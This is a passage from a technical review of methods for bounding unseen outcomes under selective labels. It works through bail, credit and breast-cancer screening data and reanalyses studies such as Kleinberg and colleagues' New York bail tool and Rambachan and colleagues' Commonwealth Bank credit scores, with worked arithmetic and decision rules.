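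An analyst can test the chosen form by extrapolating a characteristic that the court records for every defendant, such as risk stratum. High-risk defendants make up 16.0% of those released by the strict judges and 35.6% of those released by the lenient judges. Extending a straight line to full release gives 40.4%, close to the true share of 40%. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, includes a placebo extrapolation in its appendix. A poor result is a reason to distrust the form, but a good result is only mildly reassuring because unrecorded risk may not follow the same trend as the recorded stratum.

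Chen and colleagues give a condition under which differing judges determine the outcome rate exactly, with no curve to choose. With two groups of judges, the formula is

μ*(x) = difference in the share released and failing / difference in the share released

For every 200 high-risk defendants, the lenient judges release 120 more than the strict judges and record 60 more failures, so the formula gives 60/120, or 50%. For low-risk defendants it gives 10/80, or 12.5%. The formula in effect requires the additional people whom lenient judges release to fail at the same average rate as their whole stratum. The table compares the resulting ratios with those from the other two methods, with the straight line fitted separately in each stratum.

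| Outcome ratio | Bounds from lenient judges | Straight line to full release | Chen and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk stratum | 1.0 to 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| High-risk stratum | 0.75 to 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The exact condition is that the gap between judges in their chance of releasing a defendant must be unrelated to that defendant's unrecorded risk. It holds, for instance, if unrecorded information changes every judge's chance of releasing a defendant by the same number of percentage points. Such equal changes are implausible in the low-risk stratum, where lenient judges release 96.7% of defendants and strict judges release 70%. Favourable information can raise a defendant's chance of release by a lenient judge by at most 3.3 points, so it could raise the chance of release by a strict judge by no more than that. Chen and colleagues call the assumption strong and often likely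 to be violated, and they offer the bounds for cases where it is.

### Defaults on other loans

A lender may be able to see how an applicant it rejected repaid another lender. Blattner and Nelson use default on other credit, such as a credit card, as a proxy for default on a mortgage. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use such a proxy to bound μ₀(x), provided that the proxy matches the true outcome equally often among selected and unselected people.

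Among unfunded applicants with the same recorded features, let q be the share who defaulted on the card, and let a be the share whose card outcome matches the outcome they would have had on the mortgage. The lender measures a among funded applicants and assumes it is the same for unfunded ones. Let p be the unknown share of these unfunded applicants who defaulted on the card and would also have defaulted on the mortgage.

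- Card defaulters who would have repaid the mortgage make up q − p.
- Applicants who would have repaid both make up a − p, because the two outcomes match only when both are defaults or both are repayments.
- Everyone else would have defaulted on the mortgage, so μ₀ = 1 − (q − p) − (a − p) = 1 − a − q + 2p.

None of the four possible combinations can have a negative share. Therefore p is at most the smaller of a and q, and at least the larger of 0 and a + q − 1. Putting these limits into the formula gives

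|1 − a − q| ≤ μ₀ ≤ 1 − |a − q|

Suppose card and mortgage outcomes match for a = 90% of unfunded applicants, and q = 8% of them default on their card. Their mortgage default rate then lies between 2% and 18%. The rate is lowest if the 10 mismatches per 100 applicants are the 8 card defaulters, who would have repaid the mortgage, and 2 people who paid their card but would have defaulted on the mortgage. It is highest if all 10 mismatches are people who paid their card, because they and the 8 card defaulters would all have defaulted on the mortgage. If similar funded applicants default at 6%, the outcome ratio is between 1/3 and 3.

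A 90% agreement rate can be little better than chance when defaults are rare. If 6% of people default on the mortgage and 8% on the card, and the two are independent, the outcomes still match for 87% of people, because most people repay both. The width of the interval is twice the smallest of a, 1 − a, q and 1 − q, where a is the agreement rate and q is the card default rate. For a rare outcome, the proxy therefore has to agree almost always to narrow the ratio much. With 97% agreement and a card default rate of 4%, the bounds on the mortgage default rate are 1% and 7%. If the funded default rate is 2%, the ratio could still be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5.

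The equal-agreement assumption is the weak point, because funded applicants have a mortgage to pay as well as a card, while unfunded applicants have only the card. Someone who would default on both if they had a mortgage may pay the card without difficulty if they don't. If agreement among unfunded applicants is 80%, their 8% card default rate implies a mortgage default rate between 12% and 28%, so the true rate could be well above the 18% the lender took as the maximum. Applicants with no other credit have no proxy, and they may be the ones the lender knows least about.

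Rambachan and colleagues report that Blattner and Nelson's proxy satisfies, on average, the two inequalities (q ≤ a and a + q ≤ 1) that remove the absolute values from the formula. The upper bound on overall performance in their appendix subtracts the proxy rate when it should add it, so an analyst implementing the method should start from the bounds above.

### Domain constraints

Sometimes the overall outcome rate is known from another source. Balachandar and colleagues call this a prevalence constraint and apply it to breast cancer, where a diagnosis usually depends on a test that many women never have. Their data cover 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those tested received a diagnosis. The researchers used national statistics to set the rate for all the women at 2%.

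These figures give a rough outcome ratio. The 51% of women who were tested have a rate of 3%, so they contribute 1.53 percentage points to the overall rate of 2%. The remaining 0.47 points come from the 49% who were not tested, so their rate is about 0.96%, roughly a third of the rate among tested women. Part of this gap is due to differences in recorded features such as age, so the ratio among women with the same features could be closer to 1.

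The calculation is sensitive to the outside figure. A true rate of 1.8% would make the ratio 0.18, and a rate of 2.2% would make it 0.46. In the court, an error of one percentage point in the overall failure rate changes the average ratio by 0.11. Balachandar and colleagues' Bayesian model can allow for this because it accepts an approximate rate instead of an exact one.

Without the constraint, the model's estimate of cancer risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts medical evidence. Testing before 50 is unusual in the UK, so the younger women who are tested tend to be at high risk, and the model applied their risk to all women their age. With the constraint, estimated risk rose with age, as it should.

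Their other assumption, an expertise constraint, concerns decisions. In the model, a patient's chance of being tested depends on α × risk, plus direct effects of recorded features. Risk includes a part that the doctor sees but the records lack. The constraint sets some of the direct effects to zero. For example, height is allowed to affect a woman's chance of a test only through her risk of cancer. The link between height and testing is then α times the link between height and cancer, which helps to determine α and therefore how strongly doctors acted on unrecorded risk. The researchers did not apply the constraint to race, deprivation, genetic risk or age, because each could affect testing for other reasons.

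On simulated data, both constraints generally made the estimates more accurate and more precise. But the simulated data came from the same model that the researchers fitted, so these tests do not show what happens when the model is wrong. Women who were untested during the ten years but came back for a later visit provide better evidence. Among them, cancer was 2.5 times as common in the fifth with the highest predicted risk as in the fifth with the lowest (4.1% against 1.6%), though women who returned may differ from those who did not.

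Bail and credit offer fewer constraints of this kind. Health agencies estimate how common a disease is, but nobody counts the defendants who would miss court if judges released everyone. A court might borrow the rate from a neighbouring county that detains almost nobody, but it would have to argue that the two counties' defendants are similar. An expertise constraint for judges needs a feature that predicts failure to appear and affects release only through risk. Criminal history would be a poor choice, because judges may also detain people for the seriousness of their record.

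Outside figures can also reveal mistakes. Suppose the failure rate estimated from the neighbouring county's records is 32%, but the lenient judges' records imply a maximum of 30%. Unless the gap is due to chance, either the counties differ or the judges' cases were not randomly assigned. The analyst should find out which before setting any limit.

### Leaving out a recorded feature

Benchmarking estimates how large the outcome ratio would be if the court had failed to record something that it did record. The analyst drops a feature from the data, predicts the detained defendants' failure rate from the full records under selection on observables, and divides it by the released defendants' rate. In the running example, dropping the stratum gives the detained-to-released ratio of 1.6 from Section 2. An analyst who believes that the judges' private information separates detained from released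 defendants no better than the stratum does can therefore set an upper limit of about 1.6.

Benchmarking measures the strength of the information the court has and assumes that the information it lacks is no stronger, but nothing in the records supports that assumption. A judge who hears from a defendant's employer may learn more than the database holds. The ratio also depends on which feature the analyst drops, since dropping a weak predictor gives a ratio near 1. Dropping features one at a time can also understate their importance, because the remaining features may carry much of the same information. For example, dropping the number of missed court dates will change little if the analyst keeps the number of arrest warrants for missing court.

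Researchers can also test a model by withholding a feature from it. Balachandar and colleagues left family history of breast cancer out of the data for their model, which estimates each woman's unrecorded risk. Of the fifth of women with the highest estimates, 15.6% had a family history, compared with 7.5% of the fifth with the lowest. The estimates therefore reflected a real risk factor missing from the data, although this does not establish that the model estimated the size of the effect correctly.

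### Approving some rejected applicants at random

The most direct evidence comes from using a lottery to select some people whom the usual process would turn away, then releasing them or lending to them. Arnold and colleagues describe this as the ideal experiment, which judge assignment can only approximate. Because these people are selected at random, their outcome rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate for everyone eligible for the lottery, whatever private information the original decision relied on.

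Because defaults are rare, a bank needs many loans to estimate the outcome ratio precisely. Suppose the bank funds 1,000 randomly chosen applicants whom it would otherwise have refused, and similar applicants whom it normally funds default at 2%. If 30 of the 1,000 default, the estimated ratio is 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.97 to 2.03, treating the 2% as exact. The bank could not justify an upper limit on the ratio much below 2. With 10,000 loans and 300 defaults, the interval would be 1.33 to 1.67.

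A court would need fewer cases than the bank to estimate the ratio because failures are more common. If it released 50 randomly chosen defendants from the detained high-risk group and 26 failed to appear, the ratio would be 1.3, with a confidence interval of about 0.95 to 1.65. That is narrower than the bank's interval from 1,000 loans. The obstacle is legal and political, since judges would have to release people they had decided to detain.

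A lottery provides evidence only about the people who enter it. A bank may restrict it to applicants just below its usual cut-off, in which case the results provide little evidence about those further down. Applicants can also decline the offer. If the bank makes 1,000 random offers and 600 people accept, of whom 18 default, the default rate among those who accept is 3%, but the rate for the other 400 has to be assumed. If it is between half and twice the rate for those who accept, the default rate for all 1,000 is between 2.4% and 4.2%. The outcome ratio relative to funded applicants, who default at a rate of 2%, is then between 1.2 and 2.1.

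The same problem affects people whom the bank approved in the usual way but who went elsewhere. On the US platform described in Section 1, only 14.7% of approved applicants accepted their offer. Randomly approving rejected applicants would provide no evidence about the other 85.3%, so repayment records from other lenders are a more promising source for that group.

### What reject inference adds

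Reject inference fills in outcomes for rejected applicants, and it is no more reliable than the source of those outcomes. One common approach fits a model to funded loans and uses it to predict defaults among rejected applicants, which assumes an outcome ratio of 1. Retraining on these predictions enlarges the dataset but adds no information about the rejected applicants.

Other methods raise the predicted default rate of refused applicants by a fixed factor, on the view that loan officers had reasons for refusing them. Rambachan and colleagues describe these as coarse adjustments to the default rate of accepted applicants. Like the fixed ratios in earlier bail research, they produce a single figure, with no indication of how uncertain it is. If a bank funds one-third of its applicants and 2% of those funded default, a factor of 1.5 gives a default rate of 2.7% for all applicants. Even if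 a lottery of 1,000 loans produced an estimate of exactly 1.5, the overall rate could still be anywhere from 2.0% to 3.4%.

The bank cannot choose the factor by checking which value makes its model most accurate on funded loans, because the factor describes rejected applicants. A model can predict well for funded borrowers even when the assumed rate for rejected applicants is far off. Hand and Henley asked in the title of a 1993 paper whether reject inference can ever work. It can if the bank obtains new outcomes, such as repayments to other lenders or repayments on loans granted by lottery to people it would have refused, but those outcomes have the weaknesses of the proxy or lottery they come from.

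## Findings from bail and loan records

The best-known bail study predates the ratio-limit framework but varies the same unknown. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) asked whether a statistical tool could choose whom to detain better than New York City's judges. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* later published the study (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018), but the figures below come from the 2017 working paper.

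### New York City's judges and a predictive tool

The data cover arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, of which 758,027 led to a decision about release before trial. The researchers set aside 203,338 of these cases for a final check, trained the tool on 80% of the rest and tested it on the remaining 110,938. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear, so the tool predicts that outcome. It uses the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The tool is built with gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before.

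Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the tool ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. These failures were recorded, not predicted, so the judges were not selecting defendants who were safe despite their high predicted risk.

Within a given courthouse and period, chance largely determined which judge heard a case. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer and had 9.9% fewer failures. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated detaining more of the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, starting with those the tool rated riskiest. Detaining an extra 2.8 percentage points of defendants was enough to match the stricter judges' 9.9% reduction, and detaining an extra 6.6 points reduced failures by 20.1%.

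This is the contraction method from Section 7, but unseen outcomes are not a problem here because the tool only adds detentions to those the lenient judges have already ordered. Everyone those judges detained stays in jail, and the outcomes of everyone they released are on record. The result therefore holds for any outcome ratio, although the comparison with stricter judges still depends on random assignment.

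A tool that made every decision would also release some people whom judges had detained. To evaluate it, the researchers assigned each of these people the failure rate of released defendants with similar records, which assumes selection on observables. On that assumption, the tool would cut failures by 24.7% at the judges' release rate, or detain about 42% fewer people with no more failures. In a second dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where the outcome also included rearrest, it would cut failures by 18.8% or detentions by 24.5%.

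### Varying the failure rate of detained defendants

Kleinberg and colleagues tested the assumption by multiplying the predicted failure rate of some detained defendants by a factor α, capped at 100%. The table gives their results. The judges themselves detained 26.4% of defendants, and there were 11.34 failures per 100 defendants.

| α | Failures per 100 defendants, at the judges' detention rate | Reported fall in failures | Detention rate, at the judges' failure rate | Reported fall in detention |
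|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.54 | 24.7% | 15.3% | 41.9% |
| 1.5 | 8.72 | 23.0% | 16.4% | 38.4% |
| 2 | 8.90 | 21.2% | 17.3% | 34.9% |
| 3 | 9.26 | 18.4% | 19.2% | 29.4% |
| No limit | 10.49 | 14.4% | 23.4% | 18.5% |

The last row contains an error in either the rates or the percentages. A fall from 11.34 to 10.49 is 7.5%, not 14.4%, and a fall from 26.4% to 23.4% is about 11%, not 18.5%. In the other rows, the reported falls match the rates to within about two percentage points. The gain in the most pessimistic case could therefore be about half the reported gain.

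α is also not an outcome ratio for all detained defendants. At each level of predicted risk, the researchers looked at the share of defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges released. They assumed that people up to that share fail at the predicted rate, and applied α only to releases beyond it. Since the most lenient judges detained 17.1% of defendants and judges as a whole detained 26.4%, α applies to roughly two-thirds of the detained. If the two parts have similar predicted risk, an α of 2 corresponds to an average outcome ratio of about 1.65, and an α of 3 to about 2.3.

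The results barely change with α because the tool would release few of the people α applies to. When α is 1, those few account for only 36 of the 854 failures expected per 10,000 defendants under the tool, and each further increase of 1 in α adds another 36. Most of the tool's advantage comes from detaining high-risk people whom judges released, and their behavior after release is recorded.

With no limit on α, every one of these people fails to appear, and the paper calls this the worst case. It is not a worst-case bound in Manski's sense, because the other third of detained defendants still fail at the predicted rate. According to the printed rates, the tool would then prevent 85 failures per 10,000 defendants. An additional 85 failures among the people it released from that third would erase this advantage.

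Some evidence supports the assumption about this third. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on defendants released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict failures among defendants released by stricter ones. The predictions were accurate on average for every group of judges. If defendants are randomly assigned to judges, this implies that the additional people whom lenient judges release fail about as often as similar people whom strict judges also release. The test provides no evidence about the 17.1% whom even the most lenient judges detain, so α is needed for them.

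Another test compares sessions in which the same judge released different shares of defendants. Among defendants with the same predicted risk, a one-point increase in the release rate was associated with a 0.012-point increase in the failure rate (standard error 0.012). If this relationship were linear up to full release, its slope would equal δ, the difference between the failure rates of detained and similar released defendants. Extending the line to full release gives the overall rate as μ₁(x) plus the slope times π₀(x), and the formula in Section 2 gives it as μ₁(x) plus δ(x) times π₀(x).

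On that reading, detained defendants would fail 1.2 percentage points more often than similar released ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 3.6 points. Given the average failure rate of 15.2% among released defendants, the outcome ratio is about 1.1, and about 1.2 at the upper end of the interval. The estimate assumes a straight-line relationship, which may not hold among the defendants whom nearly every judge detains.

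Judges' private information may even have made their decisions worse. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a judge would detain a defendant, then used it to choose whom else to detain among the people the most lenient judges had released. Raising the detention rate by 6.6 percentage points in this way reduced failures by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% for the real judges. The model reflects only how judges usually treat people with the same records, so it leaves out whatever made a judge depart from that pattern in a particular case, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's mood. The researchers conclude that those departures added noise to the decisions.

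Judges could also have aims that are not built into the tool. Under the tool's simplest version, 90.1% of detained defendants would be Black or Hispanic, compared with 88.9% under the judges and 82.0% of all defendants. Requiring the tool to match the 82.0% share among detained defendants would still reduce failures by 23.0%. These shares do not depend on unseen outcomes, but the 23.0% reduction again assumes an α of 1.

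*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reanalyses the New York records to examine whether apparent mistakes could instead reflect judges' preferences or private information. In a related paper, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, a figure quoted in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The estimate is a minimum and concerns only some of the judges, so it is a much narrower claim than saying that a tool should replace them all.

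For New York, we can conclude that a tool could choose the additional people to detain better than stricter judges do, without assuming anything about the people already in jail. The claim that a tool could make every decision with 24.7% fewer failures requires selection on observables. A smaller gain remains even at large values of α, provided that the detained people whom lenient judges would have released are no riskier than their observed characteristics suggest.

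### A Bayesian model tested on known answers

In *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation*, Jung, Shroff and colleagues (2020) replace fixed limits with a probability model of the hidden information. They use about 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences from a large urban prosecutor's office between 2010 and 2015, with 64 recorded features per case. The decision is whether to release a defendant without payment or to set bail. The researchers ask how many defendants would fail to appear in court if a tool made that choice.

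These records show an outcome whether or not the judge set bail, so they are not a pure case of selective labels. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, the preprint of the study, reports that judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of those failed to appear. Judges set bail for the other 31%, of whom 9% failed to appear. Some of this second group stayed in jail because they could not pay, which helps explain the lower rate. The records do not show how defendants required to pay bail would have behaved without it, or how those released without bail would have behaved if it had been set.

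The method starts by predicting three quantities from the recorded features: the chance of failure after release without bail, the chance of failure with bail, and the chance that the judge sets bail. Each defendant then gets an unknown number u, which stands for everything relevant that the judge saw and the records lack. For a defendant released without bail, the model is

log odds of failure = α₀ + α₁ × μ̂₀(x) + αᵤ × u

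Here μ̂₀(x) is the predicted failure rate without bail, unlike μ₀(x) elsewhere, and these α coefficients are unrelated to Kleinberg and colleagues' multiplier. Similar equations describe the judge's decision and failure with bail. The same u appears in all three equations, so it can make a defendant both more likely to face bail and more likely to miss court.

The coefficients differ between groups of defendants sorted by predicted risk, and a prior distribution keeps them similar in neighbouring groups. Fitting the model gives a probability distribution for every unseen outcome, and adding these to the recorded outcomes gives a distribution for the failure rate under each policy. The structure of the model, especially the number of defendants in each group, determines the strength of hidden selection, so there is no Γ or Λ to choose. Smaller groups allow more hidden selection and give wider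 intervals.

To test the method, the researchers built artificial records with known outcomes. They fitted models to the real cases and used the predicted probabilities to draw a judge's decision and two outcomes for each defendant, one with bail and one without. Having both outcomes let them calculate the true failure rate of any policy. They then hid the outcome under the decision not taken, along with most of the features. One version kept only age, another kept age and gender, and a third also kept the number of missed court dates.

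The intervals contained the true failure rates in all three versions. They were widest when the method could use only age and narrowest when it could also use missed court dates. The preprint also estimated the effect of bail within subgroups defined by age, gender and missed court dates, and the intervals contained the true effect for almost all of them.

An older method with fixed limits did worse. It assumed that a hidden yes-or-no characteristic could multiply both the odds of bail and the odds of failure by at most 2, or by at most 3 in a second version. Its intervals often missed the true value, even with the limit of 3, and their width hardly changed when more information was hidden.

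This is encouraging evidence for the Bayesian method, but it comes from only three artificial datasets built from the same court records. Jung and colleagues report no coverage rate, the share of repeated trials in which a 95% interval contains the truth. They also used these datasets to choose a group size of 1,000 defendants, although the intervals contained the truth for every size they tried. The artificial outcomes were generated by logistic regressions, and the method also fits logistic equations, so real records might be a harder test. The test is also a form of benchmarking (Section 7), because the hidden information consisted of features the court had recorded.

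On the real records, some policies released more defendants than the judges did and still had lower failure rates, even after allowing for hidden information. For policies that would release nearly everyone, the estimate under selection on observables was below the whole interval. The model assumes that judges set bail for people who were riskier than their records suggest, so this result is not evidence that they did. In the model, a higher u must raise both the chance of bail and the chance of failure, much as a lower limit of 1 on the ratio rules out judges having detained the safer people. The intervals could be too high if many defendants faced bail for reasons unrelated to risk, or were safer than they looked.

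### A robust credit score at Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Rambachan and colleagues applied ratio limits to the 372,346 personal loan applications described in Section 1, which Commonwealth Bank received between July 2017 and July 2019. The median loan was AU$10,000 and the median interest rate offered was 14.9%. They set the lower ratio limit to 1 throughout, assuming that unfunded applicants are never safer than similar funded ones. This assumption excludes the possibility, raised in Section 1, that competitors drew away the safer applicants.

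The researchers first built a credit score from the upper bound on each applicant's default risk. With an upper limit of 2, the formula from Section 2 becomes

robust score = μ₁(x) × [1 + π₀(x)]

The multiplier is close to 1 for kinds of applicants whom the bank nearly always funds and close to 2 for kinds it rarely funds. In an invented example, one kind of applicant gets funding 90% of the time and defaults at 3.0%, so its robust score is 3.3%. A second kind gets funding 20% of the time and defaults at 2.5%, so its robust score is 4.5%. The second kind ranks as safer on an ordinary score but riskier on the robust score. If every kind of applicant had the same chance of funding, the ranking would not change at any ratio limit.

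In the bank's data, the robust score ranked applications considerably differently from the ordinary score. Among applications in the fifth decile of the ordinary score, 18.7% moved into the safest three or riskiest three deciles of the robust score. Among those in the third decile, 13.8% moved into the riskier half. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, switching from the ordinary score to the robust one would reverse the decision for 10.1% of all applications. Because the bank would fund a third under either score, about half of those reversals would be refusals of applications it would fund under the ordinary score, or roughly 15% of that group.

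The robust score also relies on different features. It includes the number of credit card applications a person had made, which had no weight in the ordinary score, and its weights on occupation and recent late payments are substantially different. These changes do not make the robust score more accurate. It ranks people by the worst risk that the assumption allows, and some of them may be no riskier than similar funded borrowers. It also tends to penalize applicants who resemble people refused in the past, whatever the reason for those refusals.

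### Evaluating the bank's ordinary score

The researchers next estimated how well an ordinary score, trained on funded loans, would perform across all applications. Its AUC was 0.637 under selection on observables, and between 0.575 and 0.705 with an upper ratio limit of 1.5. Both ends of that range are above 0.5, so the score ranks applicants better than chance if the limit holds. But the score could be weak (0.575) or moderately useful (0.705), and the bank's records are not enough to tell which.

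Rambachan and colleagues also report mean squared errors, but the printed figures are too large to be that measure. They give 0.143 under selection on observables. A score of zero for everyone would have a mean squared error of only 0.020, because it would be off by 1 for the 2.0% who default and exactly right for the rest. A fitted score should not do seven times worse. The square root of 0.020 is 0.141, so the printed figure is almost certainly a root mean squared error.

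The upper bound supports this reading. The printed figure rises from 0.143 to 0.182 when the ratio limit is raised from 1 to 2. Squared, it rises by 0.013, from 0.020 to 0.033. When scores are low, this change in the limit should increase the squared error by about B, the quantity from Section 2, which is roughly 1.3% for this bank. The unsquared rise is 0.039, three times as large.

The printed lower bound, by contrast, falls slightly to 0.138. With a lower ratio limit of 1, the bound can fall under the formula only if some applicants have scores above 50%, which would be surprising when so few borrowers default.

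The same correction applies to the comparison between income groups. The printed errors are 0.169 for applications below the median income and 0.136 for those above it, which the paper describes as a 24.2% gap. Squaring them gives 0.0286 and 0.0185, so the mean squared error is about 54% higher for the lower-income group. The breakdown value remains 1.69 because squaring does not change which of two positive numbers is larger.

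The lower-income group's larger squared error probably reflects its higher default rate more than a difference in how well the score separates good borrowers from bad ones. When default is rare and the score is weak, the squared error is close to the default rate. We would expect these squared errors if about 2.9% of the lower-income group and 1.9% of the higher-income group defaulted, even if the score worked equally well for both.

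AUC is a better measure of that information. Under selection on observables it was 0.616 for the lower-income group and 0.603 for the higher-income group, a small difference in favour of the group with the larger squared error. At an upper ratio limit of 1.25, the intervals were 0.581 to 0.654 and 0.567 to 0.653 respectively, so the difference could be anywhere from about 7 points in favour of the higher-income group to 9 points in favour of the lower-income group. Its size and direction are therefore undetermined, although Rambachan and colleagues write that any AUC disparity is "ruled out" at 1.25.

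They also write that ruling out the gap in squared error would require arguing that unfunded applicants are at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. Applying the same ratio to everyone would probably not remove the gap, as in the invented example in Section 5. The gap can disappear at 1.69 only if hidden selection makes unfunded higher-income applicants much riskier than they look and has almost no such effect on lower-income ones. This pattern is less plausible than a reader would assume from the number alone, which makes the finding more robust.

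### Searching for a fairer score

In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) used records from the same bank to look for a fairer score that predicts about as well as an existing one. Many scores can have nearly the same average error. The researchers' algorithm finds the score with the smallest difference between groups among those whose average error is within a chosen tolerance of the existing score's.

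The sample consists of 7,414 applications from people new to the bank. The bank funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The two groups are applicants from disadvantaged regions of Australia and all other applicants. People from disadvantaged regions made 21.7% of the applications but received 19.7% of the funded loans.

This study assumes selection on observables, unlike the later one. It uses a model trained on funded loans to fill in a predicted default risk for every unfunded applicant. In the test, the assumption is true by construction because the researchers estimated each applicant's chance of funding and of default from the recorded features, then drew artificial decisions and outcomes independently from those two probabilities.

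On all applicants in the test data, the search combined with filled-in outcomes reduced the difference in average scores between regions and had an AUC comparable to that of the benchmark scores. Its AUC was higher than that of every method trained on funded loans alone, and only one of those methods had a smaller difference between regions. Testing the same scores on funded applicants only made the differences between regions look smaller for every method and overstated AUC for some methods, including those trained on funded loans.

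The misleading differences would have been easy to avoid, because a bank can calculate average scores for all its applicants. Calculating AUC, however, requires the missing outcomes. Coston and colleagues found these errors in data without unmeasured selection, where the outcome ratio is exactly 1. Allowing for a higher ratio would add uncertainty on top of these errors.

They also applied the search to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, using records from Broward County, Florida. On a scale from 0 to 1, COMPAS scored Black defendants 0.194 higher on average than White defendants. Among alternative models whose loss was within 1% of COMPAS's, the difference ranged from −0.060 to 0.120. But the researchers had neither outcomes nor features for defendants who remained in jail, and the analysis does not account for their absence. Its conclusion therefore applies only to people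 like those in the records. A ratio limit could not extend the conclusion to the jailed defendants, because it requires the recorded features of unselected people.

### The same ratio limit in court and at the bank

Recent applications include the 2026 studies of Pennsylvania bail cases and LendingClub loans described in Section 1. In December 2025, D'Amour discussed work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that replaces some of the usual heuristics for selective labels with statistical estimators and applies those estimators in a real criminal justice setting.

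The table shows why the same limit has different effects in New York and at Commonwealth Bank. It assigns every case the average figures for its dataset, which understates the risk of New York's detained defendants. They had missed an average of 4.3 earlier court dates, compared with 1.3 for released defendants.

| | New York bail | Commonwealth Bank loans |
|---|---|---|
| Share selected | 73.6% | About one-third |
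| Outcome rate among the selected | 15.2% | 2.0% |
| Overall rate, ratio limits of 1 and 2 | 15.2% to 19.2% | 2.0% to 3.3% |
| Overall rate, worst case | 11.2% to 37.6% | 0.7% to 67.3% |

The ratio limits leave more uncertainty about bail in percentage points, but more about loans relative to the recorded rate. The overall default rate could be two-thirds higher than the recorded one, compared with about a quarter higher for failures to appear. A lender's profit depends on small differences in a low default rate, so even a narrow interval could include both profitable and unprofitable rates for a group of loans. The lender also relies much more on the ratio limit, since without it the interval covers two-thirds of all possible default rates.

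The studies also differ in how they use the missing outcomes. Most of the gain in New York comes from detaining people whose behaviour after release is on record. A bank could similarly refuse more of the applicants it now funds, and could count from its own repayment records the defaults this would have prevented. The robust score, by contrast, re-ranks all applicants, two-thirds of whom have no recorded outcome.

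New York's records also contain evidence about the size of the outcome ratio, because judges with different release rates heard similar cases. Commonwealth Bank's study has no equivalent and varies the ratio's upper limit from 1 to 3 without using outside data to choose among the values, so it provides no evidence about whether 1.25 or 1.69 is large.

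## What a deployer can and cannot decide from the bounds

A court that uses a risk score usually releases defendants whose risk is at or below a threshold and detains the rest. With ratio limits of 1/2 and 2, the failure rate in the running example is between 9.2% and 11.7% for all low-risk defendants and between 30% and 60% for all high-risk ones. If a stratum's whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, the court can decide whether to release defendants in that stratum without knowing the exact rate.

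### Thresholds inside and outside the interval

At a threshold of 25%, the court would release the low-risk stratum and detain the high-risk one. Releasing the low-risk stratum requires no ratio limit, because its failure rate would reach only 25% even if all 100 detained defendants failed. Detaining the high-risk stratum does require a limit, because its failure rate would be 20% if none of the 200 detained defendants failed. That rate reaches 25% at an outcome ratio of 1/4, so the breakdown value is 4 if the lower ratio limit is the reciprocal of the upper one. Sampling error makes the margin smaller than this value suggests, since a one-sided 95% allowance moves the lower end of the interval from 30% to 25.6%.

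At a threshold of 45%, the court would still release the low-risk stratum, but the interval for the high-risk stratum now contains the threshold. The high-risk rate reaches 45% at an outcome ratio of 1.25. An analyst who assumes selection on observables would report a rate of 40% and recommend release, without showing that a little hidden selection could reverse the recommendation. The evidence from lenient judges in Section 7 narrows the interval to between 35% and 55%, which still contains the threshold, so the court cannot decide from the bounds whether to release the high-risk stratum.

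The threshold depends on how harmful the court considers each kind of error, not on its records. Suppose the court assigns 55 units of harm to a missed court date and 45 to detaining someone who would have appeared. For a defendant whose chance of failing to appear is p, the expected harm is 55p from release and 45(1 − p) from detention. These are equal when p is 45%, so the threshold is 45%. A threshold of 25% implies that a missed court date is three times as harmful as an unnecessary detention.

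### The max-min rule

When the bounds leave the outcome open, Rambachan and colleagues use the max-min rule, which selects the decision with the best worst case. Releasing all 400 high-risk defendants could lead to as many as 240 missed court dates, a loss of 13,200 units. Detaining them all could lead to as many as 280 unnecessary detentions, a loss of 12,600 units. Detention has the smaller worst-case loss, so the rule selects it.

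The general version uses four payoffs, scaled to add up to 1:

- u₁₁, the loss from releasing someone who fails to appear
- u₁₀, the gain from releasing someone who appears
- u₀₀, the loss from detaining someone who would have appeared
- u₀₁, the gain from detaining someone who would have failed to appear

The worst case for release is that risk is at its upper bound, and the worst case for detention is that risk is at its lower bound. Comparing the two gives the rule. Release if

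(u₁₁ + u₁₀) × upper bound + (u₀₀ + u₀₁) × lower bound ≤ u₁₀ + u₀₀

The right-hand side is the ordinary threshold. The left-hand side is a weighted average of the two bounds, with weights that depend on which consequences the court counts. The table shows three ways of counting consequences that all give a threshold of 45%.

| What the court counts | Payoffs | Weighted average for the high-risk stratum | Decision |
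|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court dates and unnecessary detentions | u₁₁ = 0.55, u₀₀ = 0.45 | 46.5% | Detain |
| Only what follows release | u₁₁ = 0.55, u₁₀ = 0.45 | 60% | Detain |
| Only what follows detention | u₀₁ = 0.55, u₀₀ = 0.45 | 30% | Release |

If the court knew the failure rate, all three would lead to the same decision, because the difference in value between release and detention is the same in each. Under the max-min rule they can lead to different decisions, so a court that adopts it has to justify which consequences it counts as well as its threshold. The court could instead minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from the decision that would have been best in hindsight. That rule compares the midpoint of the interval with the threshold, whichever consequences the court counts. Here both are 45%, so the result is a tie.

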